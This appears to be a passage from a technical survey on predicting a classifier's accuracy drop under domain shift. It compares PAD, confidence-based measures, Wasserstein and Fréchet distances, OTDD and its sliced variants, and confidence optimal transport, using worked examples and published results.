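They compared both distances with two other kinds of measure. The confidence measure is the drop from source to target in the average probability the classifier gives its own answers. The calibrated version first rescales these probabilities to better match the classifier's accuracy on source data. Reverse classification labels the target texts with the classifier's own answers, trains a new classifier on them, and measures how much worse the new classifier does on the source. The corrected version allows for errors that would arise even without a shift. The table gives the MAE of each forecast in accuracy points. Its last column comes from an experiment in which they added a marker to every text.

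| Forecast based on | Sentiment | Tagging | Sentiment, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop of the reference domains | 5.2 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.6 |
| Confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| Calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |
| Reverse classification | 2.88 | 1.08 | 3.63 |
| Reverse classification, corrected | 2.92 | 1.05 | 3.67 |
| All measures together | 2.22 | 1.03 | 3.02 |

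On sentiment, PAD halved the baseline's error and PAD* did slightly better. The gap between PAD and PAD* was wider for the largest error, which was 12.77 points for the baseline, 8.16 for PAD and 4.64 for PAD*. Saturation is a plausible reason, because PAD ranged from 0.65 to 1 and PAD* from about 0.5 to 0.9, which gave PAD* more room to separate the harder domains from the easier ones.

The tagging results are much weaker. PAD, calibrated confidence and plain reverse classification have a higher MAE than the baseline on tagging, although Elsahar and Gallé write that all their measures improve on it significantly. PAD* and uncalibrated confidence improve on the baseline by 0.17 points. The drops on tagging were similar to one another, which favoured the baseline, and each line was fitted to at most seven other domains.

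### Markers that identify the domain

Elsahar and Gallé then tested what happens when the domains differ in a way unrelated to the task. They repeated the sentiment experiment with one marker at the start of every source text and a different one at the start of every target text. The markers make it trivial to tell the domains apart but don't change the sentiment of any review.

PAD became useless because the domain classifier could tell the domains apart from the first word alone, so it made no mistakes and PAD was at its maximum for every pair. When all the reference domains are at the same distance, every slope fits equally well, and the line can only predict the average drop. This is why PAD and the baseline have the same MAE, 4.35, and the same largest error, 10.79.

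PAD* did slightly worse than the baseline, which surprised Elsahar and Gallé, since the marker doesn't help with sentiment and the task network should have learned to discard it. They compared networks of different depths and found that the forecasts suffered mainly in the shallowest ones. In networks of depth 2, PAD* was between about 0.96 and 1 for all pairs. A line fitted to such small differences mostly follows noise, which would explain an error above the baseline's. In networks of depth 5, PAD* again varied widely between pairs, and the forecasts recovered. Their explanation is that the higher layers of a deep network learn to ignore the marker.

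That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The network trained only on source texts, all of which carried the same marker, so nothing in its training taught it to treat the target marker as irrelevant. Training on the source alone can also increase PAD, as *IDEAL* (2026) reports for a network that classifies emotions from brain signals and eye movements. In its full system, which trains the network to bring the domains together, deeper layers had consistently lower PAD than shallow ones. An engineer who relies on PAD* should therefore measure it on the network they plan to use and not assume that depth has removed the irrelevant differences.

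Calibrated confidence barely changed, from an MAE of 2.67 without markers to 2.81 with them. It depends on the probabilities that the classifier gives to its answers, and a marker that doesn't affect those answers should hardly affect the probabilities either. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the baseline's error fell from 5.2 to 4.35, but the order of the measures clearly reversed, and the best forecast without markers became the worst with them.

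Markers of this kind also occur outside experiments, such as a model number that a scanner prints in the corner of every image or a sentence that ends every review on a website. When PAD is close to its maximum, it is worth checking which features the domain classifier relies on. With a linear classifier on word counts this takes minutes, because the words with the largest weights are the ones that separate the domains. If those words are irrelevant to the task, the engineer can delete them and compute PAD again.

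### How many reference domains

Elsahar and Gallé repeated their regressions with randomly selected reference domains, five times for each number of domains, starting from two. The error fell as they added domains, and from these results they estimated that about three are enough. In *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*, an article about the study, they add that the labels have to be paid for only once, because forecasts for further domains need no new ones.

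All but two of the sentiment domains were categories of Amazon reviews, so three reference domains usually resembled the target in length, format and style. For another kind of target, the distances of all three might fall in a different range from the target's. After retraining the classifier, an engineer can reuse the labelled reference data but has to measure the accuracy drops and fit the line again.

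### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use PAD to check whether training has made two domains harder to tell apart. *SuperCM* reports that its training method lowered PAD on the two Office-31 pairs from 1.97 and 1.98 to 1.92. *IDEAL* reports that PAD fell to about 0.002, compared with 0.17 for DANN, the network by Ganin and colleagues. *TMT* (2025) uses PAD to measure transferability for models that label every region of an image. None of these figures is a forecast of an accuracy drop, and accuracy can still drop a lot when PAD is near 0 after such training, as Zhao and colleagues' example of the shifted intervals showed.

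*PAS* (2026) comes closer to forecasting. It tests whether several measures can predict, before adaptation, how accurate a model will be after it is adapted to unlabelled target data. The results therefore don't transfer directly to a fixed classifier. On four DomainNet domains (clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches), the Pearson correlation between closeness by PAD and accuracy was 0.50 with features from the image network ResNet-101 and 0.18 with features from ViT-Base, a more recent type of network.

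With ResNet-101, PAD lay between 1.64 and 1.82 for all pairs, so the domain classifier misclassified 4% to 9% of images, while accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 58.1%. PAD between photographs and sketches was 1.82 in both directions, but models adapted from sketches to photographs reached 55.3% accuracy, and those adapted from photographs to sketches reached 41.0%.

Fitting a separate line for each source domain, as Elsahar and Gallé do, would account for that asymmetry but would not make the forecast accurate here. With sketches as the source, clip art is the nearest target (1.64) and photographs are the farthest (1.82), yet accuracy was almost the same on both, at 56.7% and 55.3%. Accuracy was lower, at 45.8%, on paintings, which lie between them at 1.78.

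## Optimal-transport distances between inputs or features

Once a domain classifier makes no mistakes, PAD stays at 2 even if the domains move farther apart. Transport distances keep growing, because they measure how far the source inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the target's. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* by Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016) describes the original transport problem as shipping ore from mines to factories at the lowest total cost.

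### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

A coupling is a distribution over pairs (x, y) of a source input and a target input, where x follows the source distribution and y follows the target distribution. It describes one way to move the mass of the source distribution onto the target distribution. Given a cost function for moving one unit of mass from x to y, the optimal transport problem is to find the coupling with the lowest average cost.

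If the cost is the distance between x and y, the lowest average cost is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, or W1. The distance of order 2, or W2, is the square root of the lowest average cost when the cost is the squared distance.

In the earlier example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1. One coupling pairs each source input with a randomly chosen target input, which moves inputs by 1/3 on average. A better coupling keeps the inputs in order and sends x to 0.5 + x/2. An input at 0 moves by 0.5, an input at 1 doesn't move, and the average move is 0.25.

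### The dual form

We can prove that no plan moves points by less than 0.25 on average with a second definition of W1, which uses 1-Lipschitz functions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. Under any plan, the average of such a function over the target exceeds its average over the source by at most the average distance moved, so the difference between the two averages is a lower bound on W1. The function f(x) = x averages 0.5 over the source and 0.75 over the target, so W1 is at least 0.25. The ordered plan moves points by 0.25 on average, so W1 is exactly 0.25.

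By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W1 equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average on the source and its average on the target. The H-divergence has a similar form, but uses sets picked out by classifiers instead of Lipschitz functions.

### Units

Multiplying every input in the example by ten makes the source uniform between 0 and 10 and the target uniform between 5 and 10, which raises W1 from 0.25 to 2.5. The H-divergence for threshold classifiers stays at 1, because a threshold at 10t now picks out the same inputs that a threshold at t did before. A classifier whose threshold is also multiplied by ten makes the same mistakes as before, so its accuracy drop doesn't change.

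Multiplying all features by the same factor does not change the forecast if the engineer recomputes every distance and refits the line, because the slope is divided by that factor. When features have different units, however, the choice of units can change which dataset is farther from the source. Suppose a classifier uses patients' weight and height. Patients at hospital A are all 10 kg heavier than the source patients, and patients at hospital B are all 0.1 m taller. With height in metres, A is at distance 10 and B at 0.1. With height in millimetres, A is still at 10 but B is at 100. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the source removes the dependence on units, but it gives every feature the same importance whether or not the classifier relies on it.

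### Bounds on target error

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound for predictors that output a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of class 1. Error is the average absolute difference between the output and the labelling function, which they assume is the same in both domains. They also assume that every predictor in H is K-Lipschitz, so its output changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. Then, for every h in H,

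T(h) ≤ S(h) + 2K × W1 + λ,

where λ is the ideal joint error, as before. The proof follows the one for the HΔH-divergence and changes only the step from source to target. If h and h* are both K-Lipschitz, the gap between their outputs changes by at most 2K per unit of distance. By the dual form, the average gap then changes by at most 2K × W1.

This bound does not depend on the inputs' units, because multiplying the inputs by ten multiplies W1 by ten and divides K by ten. A forecast based on W1 alone leaves out K, the factor that converts distance into error.

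Redko and colleagues obtain a bound without K: T(h) ≤ S(h) + W1 + λ, plus a term for the sample size. Instead of using K, they restrict H to functions built from a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and require each function's norm, a measure of how sharply it varies, to be at most 1. The transport cost is the distance between inputs as the kernel measures it. With the popular Gaussian kernel, that cost can never exceed √2, so this version of W1 has an upper limit, as PAD does. Its value depends on the width chosen for the kernel, much as ordinary W1 depends on the units of the inputs.

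The proof first bounds the change in error by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the two domains' average kernel features, and then shows that this discrepancy is at most W1. The bound therefore also holds with the discrepancy in place of W1, which is a stronger result than the theorem.

### Classifiers that make hard decisions

Accuracy depends on the class a classifier picks, and a function that jumps from class 0 to class 1 at a boundary is not K-Lipschitz for any K. Shen and colleagues defend their Lipschitz assumption by pointing out that the layers of a neural network are Lipschitz and that regularisation, which keeps the weights small, stops K from becoming too large. This argument is reasonable for the network's output probabilities, but it doesn't cover the final choice of class.

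Accuracy can drop sharply even when W1 is small. As an extreme example, suppose the correct rule assigns class 1 to inputs of 0.50 and above, but the learned threshold is 0.51. If source inputs lie between 0.49 and 0.50 and target inputs between 0.50 and 0.51, the classifier gets every source input right and every target input wrong. W1 is 0.01, and accuracy drops by 100 points.

If the classifier's probability of class 1 rises by 5 per unit of input and passes one half at 0.51, its average absolute error rises only from 0.425 to 0.525. This increase of 0.1 equals 2K × W1, so the theorem holds for the probabilities. But λ is now 0.95, because no predictor with a slope this small can match a rule that jumps at 0.50. The Lipschitz assumption excludes the perfect threshold classifier from H, so the bound is useless.

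Changing the transport cost can make every hard decision Lipschitz. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes that if the cost of moving between any two different points is the same, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation, which is half the variation distance. However, it then has both faults of the variation distance.

Another option is to assume a margin. If every source and target input lies at least m from the decision boundary, inputs that receive different classes are at least 2m apart, so the decision is Lipschitz on the source and target inputs with K = 1/(2m). An engineer can check the margin of the classifier in use without labels, but the proof also requires a margin for h*, which is unknown.

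### Estimating the distance from samples

With n inputs from each domain, the exact transport problem is a linear program. The number of steps needed to solve it grows as n³, according to *Improved Complexity Analysis of the Sinkhorn and Greenkhorn Algorithms for Optimal Transport* (2023). When inputs have a single feature, sorting both samples and pairing them in order solves the problem faster.

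Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made larger problems practical by adding a penalty that favours spread-out plans. The penalty has a strength ε, and the procedure is short:

1. Compute the cost c of moving each source input to each target input, and arrange the costs in a table with one row per source input.
2. Replace each c with exp(−c/ε), which is large for cheap moves.
3. Rescale each row so that it adds up to the weight of its source input.
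4. Rescale each column so that it adds up to the weight of its target input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both sets of totals are right. The table is now the plan, and multiplying its entries by the costs and adding them up gives the distance.

*A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) gives a running time of about n² log n. For 10,000 inputs per domain, that is roughly a thousand times fewer steps than n³.

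The penalty spreads the plan's mass over more routes. Suppose inputs can only be 0 or 1, and half of the source inputs and three quarters of the target inputs are 1. The exact plan moves a quarter of the mass from 0 to 1, so W1 is 0.25. With ε = 0.5, the procedure gives 0.267, because a little mass also moves from 1 to 0. For the same reason, the penalty makes the cost of moving a dataset onto itself greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half the cost of moving each dataset onto itself.

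Shen and colleagues estimate W1 from the dual form instead. They train a network, the critic, to maximize its average output on source inputs minus its average output on target inputs, with a penalty if its output changes too steeply. The critic serves the same purpose as the domain classifier in PAD, but its score has no upper limit.

All of these methods still need large samples when there are many features. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. However 10,000 points are placed in the cube, a random location is on average at least 0.33 from the nearest one. W1 between a sample of 10,000 and the distribution it came from is therefore at least 0.33. W1 between two such samples is also at least 0.33 on average, although the true distance is 0. For comparison, moving the cube by 0.1 along every feature produces a true distance of 0.32. Halving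 the lower bound takes 1,024 times as much data.

*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gives a guarantee of the same kind. The probability that a sample of n inputs lies farther than r from its distribution shrinks exponentially in n × r^d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and r = 0.1, n must be ten billion for that product to reach 1. The sampling term in the theorem by Redko and colleagues shrinks as 1/√n for any number of features. That is too fast to be right for the ten-dimensional cube, where the distance shrinks as 1/n^(1/10).

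The sample distance is too high on average, so it loosens a bound without making it false, whereas PAD is too low on average. For forecasting, the remedy for both is to use the same number of inputs from every domain. The blurred distance may need fewer inputs, because *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) reports that it seems to have better statistical properties than the exact distance, in theory and in practice.

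### Which features to compare

Most studies compute transport distances on a network's internal features, partly to work with fewer dimensions. *Wireless Dataset Similarity* compares datasets of radio-channel descriptions, in which a 32 × 32 table of readings flattens to 1,024 numbers. It first reduces these to a few dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then computes a Wasserstein distance for each dimension separately. These one-dimensional distances can be computed by sorting, but they don't capture how the dimensions vary together.

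The choice of features determines which differences a distance detects. Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) show in *MSW* that distances computed in the feature space of a pretrained network barely react to simple perturbations of the images, because the features hardly change. They instead apply fixed filters to the pixels and compare the responses using one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. This method detects smaller perturbations and needs far fewer images. The added sensitivity helps predict a drop in accuracy only if the perturbations also affect the classifier. If a slight blur doesn't lower its accuracy, a distance that reacts to the blur is misleading.

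Distances from different feature spaces are not comparable, since each network has its own scale. *RINO* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, where models classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. For several models, it reports the W1 between the features of two jet collections and the accuracy outside the training domain. JetCLR had a W1 of about 0.13 and an accuracy of 70.0%, while an ordinary supervised model had a W1 of about 0.74 and an accuracy of 78.6%. RINO's own model had both the smallest distance and the highest accuracy, but across the five models it was compared with, distance and accuracy had a correlation of about +0.3, when it should be negative if larger distances predict lower accuracy. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that raw distances are not a reliable way to choose between two networks.

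### The Fréchet distance

If both distributions are Gaussian, or bell-shaped, W2 has a formula. With one feature, its square is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With many features, it is

|m − m′|² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½),

where m and m′ are the mean feature vectors, and Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, derives the formula by finding the best plan, which stretches and shifts one bell onto the other.

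The Fréchet distance between two datasets is this quantity, computed from their measured means and covariances whether or not the features are Gaussian. Papers usually report the squared value. For the two uniform distributions, the means are 0.5 and 0.75 and the standard deviations are 0.289 and 0.144, so the squared distance is 0.0625 + 0.0208 = 0.083. This equals the exact squared W2 because the formula also holds for two distributions of the same shape, as Peyré shows.

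For other distributions, the Fréchet distance can be smaller than W2 but never larger. Suppose half the source inputs are −1 and half are 1, while three quarters of the target inputs are 0, an eighth are −2 and an eighth are 2. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their Fréchet distance is 0, even though the two share no values and W2 is 1. But computing the Fréchet distance requires only estimates of the means and covariances, not a transport solver.

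### Deng and Zheng's altered test sets

Deng and Zheng regressed accuracy on the Fréchet distance, which they computed from the classifier's features just before its final layer. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make each altered test set, they replaced the backgrounds of the MNIST test images with patches of one randomly chosen photograph and applied three transformations chosen at random from six. They fitted the regression on 2,000 of these sets and validated it on another 1,000. For natural images, they took a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on 12 classes from the photo collection COCO, such as dog and bicycle, and made 1,600 sets.

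The first method fits a straight line to the Fréchet distance. The second trains a small neural network on the distance, the mean features and a condensed form of the covariance. The third uses no distance and computes the share of images on which the classifier's top probability exceeds 0.7. The table gives the true accuracy on five unaltered datasets and each method's prediction, in percent.

| Test set | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
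|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.46 | 26.28 | 27.52 | 10.09 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.08 | 50.14 | 64.11 | 43.60 |
| Pascal | 86.13 | 83.87 | 87.76 | 88.34 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 79.77 | 89.39 | 93.28 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 83.19 | 91.82 | 90.17 |

Over the five sets, the MAE is 7.3 points for the line, 2.1 for the neural network and 7.9 for the confidence count. The confidence count is excellent on photographs but very poor on digits, and raising its cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers its forecast for ImageNet from 90.17% to 81.33%.

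Across the three photo collections, a larger Fréchet distance went with higher accuracy, so the line ranks them in reverse order, despite the Spearman correlation of −0.91 on the altered sets. The line's prediction for Caltech was almost 14 points too low, which Deng and Zheng attribute to that collection's simple backgrounds and prominent objects. These make the pictures easy to classify but very different from COCO's cluttered scenes. In the altered sets, nearly every change that increased the distance also made the images harder to classify, and the line was fitted to that pattern. The network could learn from the mean features that some distant sets are easy.

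The network needs far more data for fitting than the line does. The line was already stable with 50 altered sets because it has only two numbers to fit, while the network did badly with few sets or small ones. Deng and Zheng also made two altered versions of each of the three photo collections, with transformations they had not used for fitting, such as shearing and cutting out patches. The network had a lower error than the line on all six of these sets and on the three originals. The line made reasonable forecasts for Pascal, ImageNet and their altered versions, but failed on Caltech and both of its altered versions.

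They warn that the method gives a forecast even when it should not. The forecast would be wrong for a dataset with entirely different classes, and might be wrong for one made up of ambiguous or adversarial images.

### Wasserstein distances and measured losses in 2026

Recent studies test transport distances on real domains, mostly using correlations. In the largest, Zhang and colleagues compare countries. They pair images or texts by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors but not their lengths. Cosine distance does not obey the triangle inequality, so the bounds above do not apply to it.

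The loss to be predicted is measured relative to a model trained on the target country. On Flickr photographs from 62 countries, larger distances went with larger losses (Spearman correlation 0.71). On GeoDE, a collection of photographs of 40 kinds of object, the correlation was only 0.34.

They also computed distances using only the coordinates where the pictures were taken. GeoCLIP, a network trained on Flickr photographs to turn a latitude and longitude into features, gave 0.70 and 0.33 on the same two collections. It was the best of their single measures on satellite images (0.65) and on Flickr captions (0.54). Plain distance over the Earth's surface reached only 0.42 on the Flickr photographs and captions. A forecaster could therefore rank countries before collecting any data from them. The near-equal results also suggest that the image distance mostly reflects broad differences between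 countries and may be of little use for comparing two datasets from the same place.

In *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, distances on UMAP features had Pearson correlations above 0.85 with the performance of a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. The models compressed radio signals, a task without classes. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.73 and a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between a W2 distance and test loss, for models trained on networks from one group of animals and tested on another. That distance compares each class separately, so it requires target labels, which are not available when predicting accuracy on unlabeled data.

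Transport distances can separate domain pairs that PAD scores almost the same. In *Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (2026), a domain classifier was right 97.3% to 98.0% of the time on all three pairs of domains, which puts PAD between 1.89 and 1.92. The Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.011 to 0.032. A wider range improves a forecast only if the distances track the accuracy drops, which depends on the features. Elyasi and colleagues compared hand-designed image measurements, the features of a network trained to reconstruct ultrasound images, and those of the network that outlines the ventricle. The distance measure most informative about the performance loss differed among the three feature sets, so an engineer has to choose the measure and the features together, using reference domains.

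## Transport costs that take labels into account

The transport distances described so far compare only inputs or features, so they are zero between two datasets that contain the same images, even if the labels differ. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) introduced the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which adds the cost of changing an example's label to the cost of moving its features.

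### A distance between labels

The new cost requires a distance between labels, but there is no obvious distance between "car" and "dog", and two datasets may have no classes in common. OTDD therefore represents each label by the distribution of the inputs with that label. The distance between label y in one dataset and label y′ in the other, written W(y, y′), is the Wasserstein distance of order p between their two distributions. Comparing only the average input of each class would be simpler, but Alvarez-Melis and Fusi consider that too crude for real data.

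The distance between two labelled examples (x, y) and (x′, y′) is then

d = (|x − x′|^p + W(y, y′)^p)^(1/p).

OTDD is the Wasserstein distance of order p between the two datasets, with d as the distance between examples. It equals the p-th root of the lowest average d^p over all couplings. With p = 1, it is the average distance the inputs move plus the average distance between their old and new labels. Computing it requires no classifier or training.

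### Two classes per dataset

Suppose inputs have one feature, and the source has four examples, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 4 and 5. The target has the same four inputs, but class A is at 0 and 4, and class B is at 1 and 5. W1 between the source and target inputs is 0.

With p = 1, we first compute the distances between labels. Turning the source's class A {0, 1} into the target's class A {0, 4} moves one input by 0 and the other by 3, so the distance is the average, 1.5. The distance between the two B classes is also 1.5, and the distance from either source class to the opposite target class is 2.5.

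The best plan leaves every input in place. The inputs at 0 and 5 keep their class and cost 1.5 each. The inputs at 1 and 4 change class and cost 2.5 each. Moving the input at 1 to 4 would keep it in class A, but would cost 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The OTDD is the average cost, 2.

The table compares this target with two others. The classifier, which gets every source example right, answers A below 3 and B above 3.

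| Target | W1 between inputs | OTDD | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 and 4, B at 1 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| A at 1 and 2, B at 5 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A at 4 and 5, B at 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, each example and its class move by 1, so the OTDD is the same as in the first row, but the classifier still gets everything right. In the third row, the two class names are swapped. The target's class B contains exactly the inputs of the source's class A, so OTDD treats them as the same label, and the distance is 0 even though accuracy falls to 0%.

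Fan and Alvarez-Melis (2023), in *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics*, count it as an advantage that their OTDD-based methods ignore class names. This is an advantage if the model will be trained further on the target dataset, because a new final layer can learn the new names. It doesn't help with a fixed classifier, which keeps using the old names.

OTDD also requires target labels, since W(y, y′) compares the inputs of each class. A forecaster who has enough target labels can measure target accuracy directly. Replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions doesn't help. In the first row of the table, the classifier would label 0 and 1 as A and 4 and 5 as B, which matches the source exactly, so the OTDD would be 0 even though accuracy has halved.

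### The Gaussian shortcut

Computing OTDD requires solving one transport problem inside another. If the program solved the inner problem again for every pair of examples, the number of steps could grow as n^5 log n for datasets of n examples. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi instead compute the distance between each pair of classes once and store it. For two datasets the size of MNIST, with ten classes of about 6,000 images each, this still requires solving 100 transport problems between sets of about 6,000 images.

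One shortcut replaces the inputs of each class with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance. The formula behind the Fréchet distance then gives the order-2 distance between two classes without a transport solver. With d features, the label step takes about n²d + d³ steps instead of n^5 log n. The outer problem of matching the examples remains, but the Sinkhorn algorithm can solve it approximately.

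Like the Fréchet distance, the shortcut can underestimate the exact value but never exceed it. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also give an upper limit that is easy to compute, so an engineer can find a range that contains the exact value.

### Results after fine-tuning

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested whether OTDD predicts transferability. For each pair of datasets, they trained a network on the source, fine-tuned it on the target, and compared its error with that of a network trained on the target alone. If the target-only network has an error of 10% and the fine-tuned one 8%, the relative drop in error is 20%. A useful distance should correlate negatively with this drop, because a distant source should help less.

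The first experiment used five collections of small greyscale images: the digits of MNIST and USPS, the letters of EMNIST, the Japanese characters of KMNIST and the clothing of Fashion-MNIST. The network, LeNet-5, has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers. Fine-tuning changed only the fully connected layers. OTDD was smallest between MNIST and EMNIST, not between the two digit collections. EMNIST was also the best source for MNIST, even though a classifier trained on letters would get every digit wrong without fine-tuning.

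The class distances alone can indicate which classes correspond. Between MNIST and USPS, they were mostly smallest for the same digit, although the computation was not given this correspondence. The exception was the USPS zero, which was far from every MNIST digit.

In a second experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi rotated, cropped or distorted the MNIST images and then adapted the network to USPS. They report a Spearman correlation of −0.85 between OTDD and the relative drop in error across the 11 versions of MNIST. Cropping reduced the distance and helped adaptation, while most rotations did the opposite.

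They did the same on a larger scale, changing the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and adapting a ResNet-50 to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They again found a strong correlation after discarding pairs whose accuracy varied too much between runs. Both experiments show that OTDD can help choose among versions of one dataset, an easier task than comparing unrelated datasets.

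The text experiment is closer to that harder task. It covered seven datasets of news articles, encyclopedia entries, reviews and questions, giving 42 ordered pairs. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each sentence into 768 numbers, and computed OTDD on these. They fine-tuned BERT on the whole source dataset, then on only 100 target examples per class.

The Spearman correlation was −0.59. Training on the source often made the result much worse than starting from BERT directly, by up to about 80% in relative error. The 42 pairs are not independent evidence, because each distance appears twice, once for each direction.

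None of these experiments measured the accuracy of an unchanged classifier on the target, so their correlations are weak evidence about accuracy drops. Even for transferability, Wang and colleagues report conflicting results across studies about which measure is most reliable, and find that small changes in the experimental conditions can alter the ranking. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately defined OTDD without reference to a classifier, so two classifiers trained on the same source have the same OTDD to every target, even if one loses 3 points of accuracy and the other loses 30.

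### Sliced OTDD

The exact distance is too slow for large datasets, and much of the later work tries to approximate it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, reduce every labelled example to one number, because sorting solves a transport problem between numbers. Their sliced OTDD works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in feature space and project every input onto it, which gives one number per input.
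2. For each class, take the projected numbers of its inputs and compute five moments, which are averages of powers such as the mean and the mean square. Divide each by a factorial to keep high powers from growing too large.
3. Combine an example's projected input with the five moments of its class, using random weights. Each example is now a single number that depends on its features and its label.
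4. Sort the numbers of the two datasets and compute the Wasserstein distance between them.
5. Repeat with new random choices, typically 10,000 times or more, and average the results.

For a given number of projections, the running time grows slightly faster than the number of examples and does not depend on the number of classes. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of projections, so halving it takes four times as many projections.

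Nguyen and colleagues compared sliced and exact OTDD with the gap in accuracy between a network fine-tuned on the full target dataset and one adapted from the source. On the digit, letter and clothing collections, sliced OTDD had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the gap, and exact OTDD had roughly the same. The sign is positive because the gap should grow with distance. This correlation is a weak basis for choosing a source dataset, and it is much weaker than the −0.85 for altered copies of MNIST.

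On the text datasets, exact OTDD had a slightly higher Spearman correlation than the sliced version. The Pearson correlation was 0.48 for both, and the sliced version took about a tenth of the time.

Sliced OTDD showed its clearest gain over exact OTDD in a repeat of the Tiny-ImageNet experiment. Its Spearman correlation with CIFAR-10 accuracy was −0.74, compared with −0.70 for the exact version. It took about 53,000 seconds (15 hours) with 50,000 images per dataset, while the exact version took more than 74,000 seconds (21 hours) with 5,000. In a separate timing test, the competing distances ran out of memory on datasets of about 30,000 examples.

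Other shortcuts still require solving some of the transport problems. One turns each label into a vector and then solves only 2C transport problems for C classes, according to *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025). Nguyen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.37 for this method on the digit, letter and clothing collections.

Newer methods also use slicing. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a double-sliced distance that treats a dataset as a collection of class distributions. Over 100 random splits of each dataset, this distance correlated more strongly with exact OTDD than sliced OTDD did. *Vertical Sliced Wasserstein Distances for Meta-Measures* (2026) introduces a successor that was faster to compute than both the double-sliced distance and sliced OTDD on subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every number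 of projections tested.

Slicing also suits data that cannot be shared. *Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) shows how to compute a related distance between labelled datasets without pooling them, which could interest hospitals that are not allowed to share scans.

These comparisons use exact OTDD as the reference and measure how closely and quickly a substitute reproduces it. Even a perfect substitute would give a distance of 0 between two datasets that differ only in having two class names swapped.

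### Matching predictions to class proportions

Another way to use labels in a transport problem needs none from the target. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, compare the classifier's predicted probabilities on the target with the class proportions of the source. Their method, confidence optimal transport or COT, estimates the target error directly, so it requires no reference domains and no fitted line:

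1. Run the classifier on n target inputs and record the probability it gives to each class.
2. Write down n labels in the same proportions as in the source data.
3. Set the cost of giving a label to an input at 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.
4. Assign the labels to the inputs, using each label once, so that the average cost is as low as possible. This average is the estimated error.

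Subtracting the source error from the estimate gives the forecast accuracy drop. Each label is a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The cost is the largest gap between an entry in this list and the matching predicted probability, which always equals 1 minus the predicted probability of the assigned class.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds, and each class makes up a third of the source data. The classifier gives three target photographs these probabilities:

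| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The classifier answers "cat" every time. Its average confidence is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63, so the estimated error based on confidence alone is 37%. COT assigns one cat label, one dog label and one bird label to the three photographs. Of the six possible assignments, the one with the lowest average cost labels photograph 1 a cat, photograph 2 a dog and photograph 3 a bird. The costs are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, which average to an estimated error of 50%. If that assignment is correct, the true error is 67%, so COT's estimate is still too low but closer than the one based on confidence.

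COT's error estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence. Average confidence corresponds to the same transport problem without the limit on how often each label can appear, so every input takes its most probable label. Adding the limit cannot reduce the minimum transport cost.

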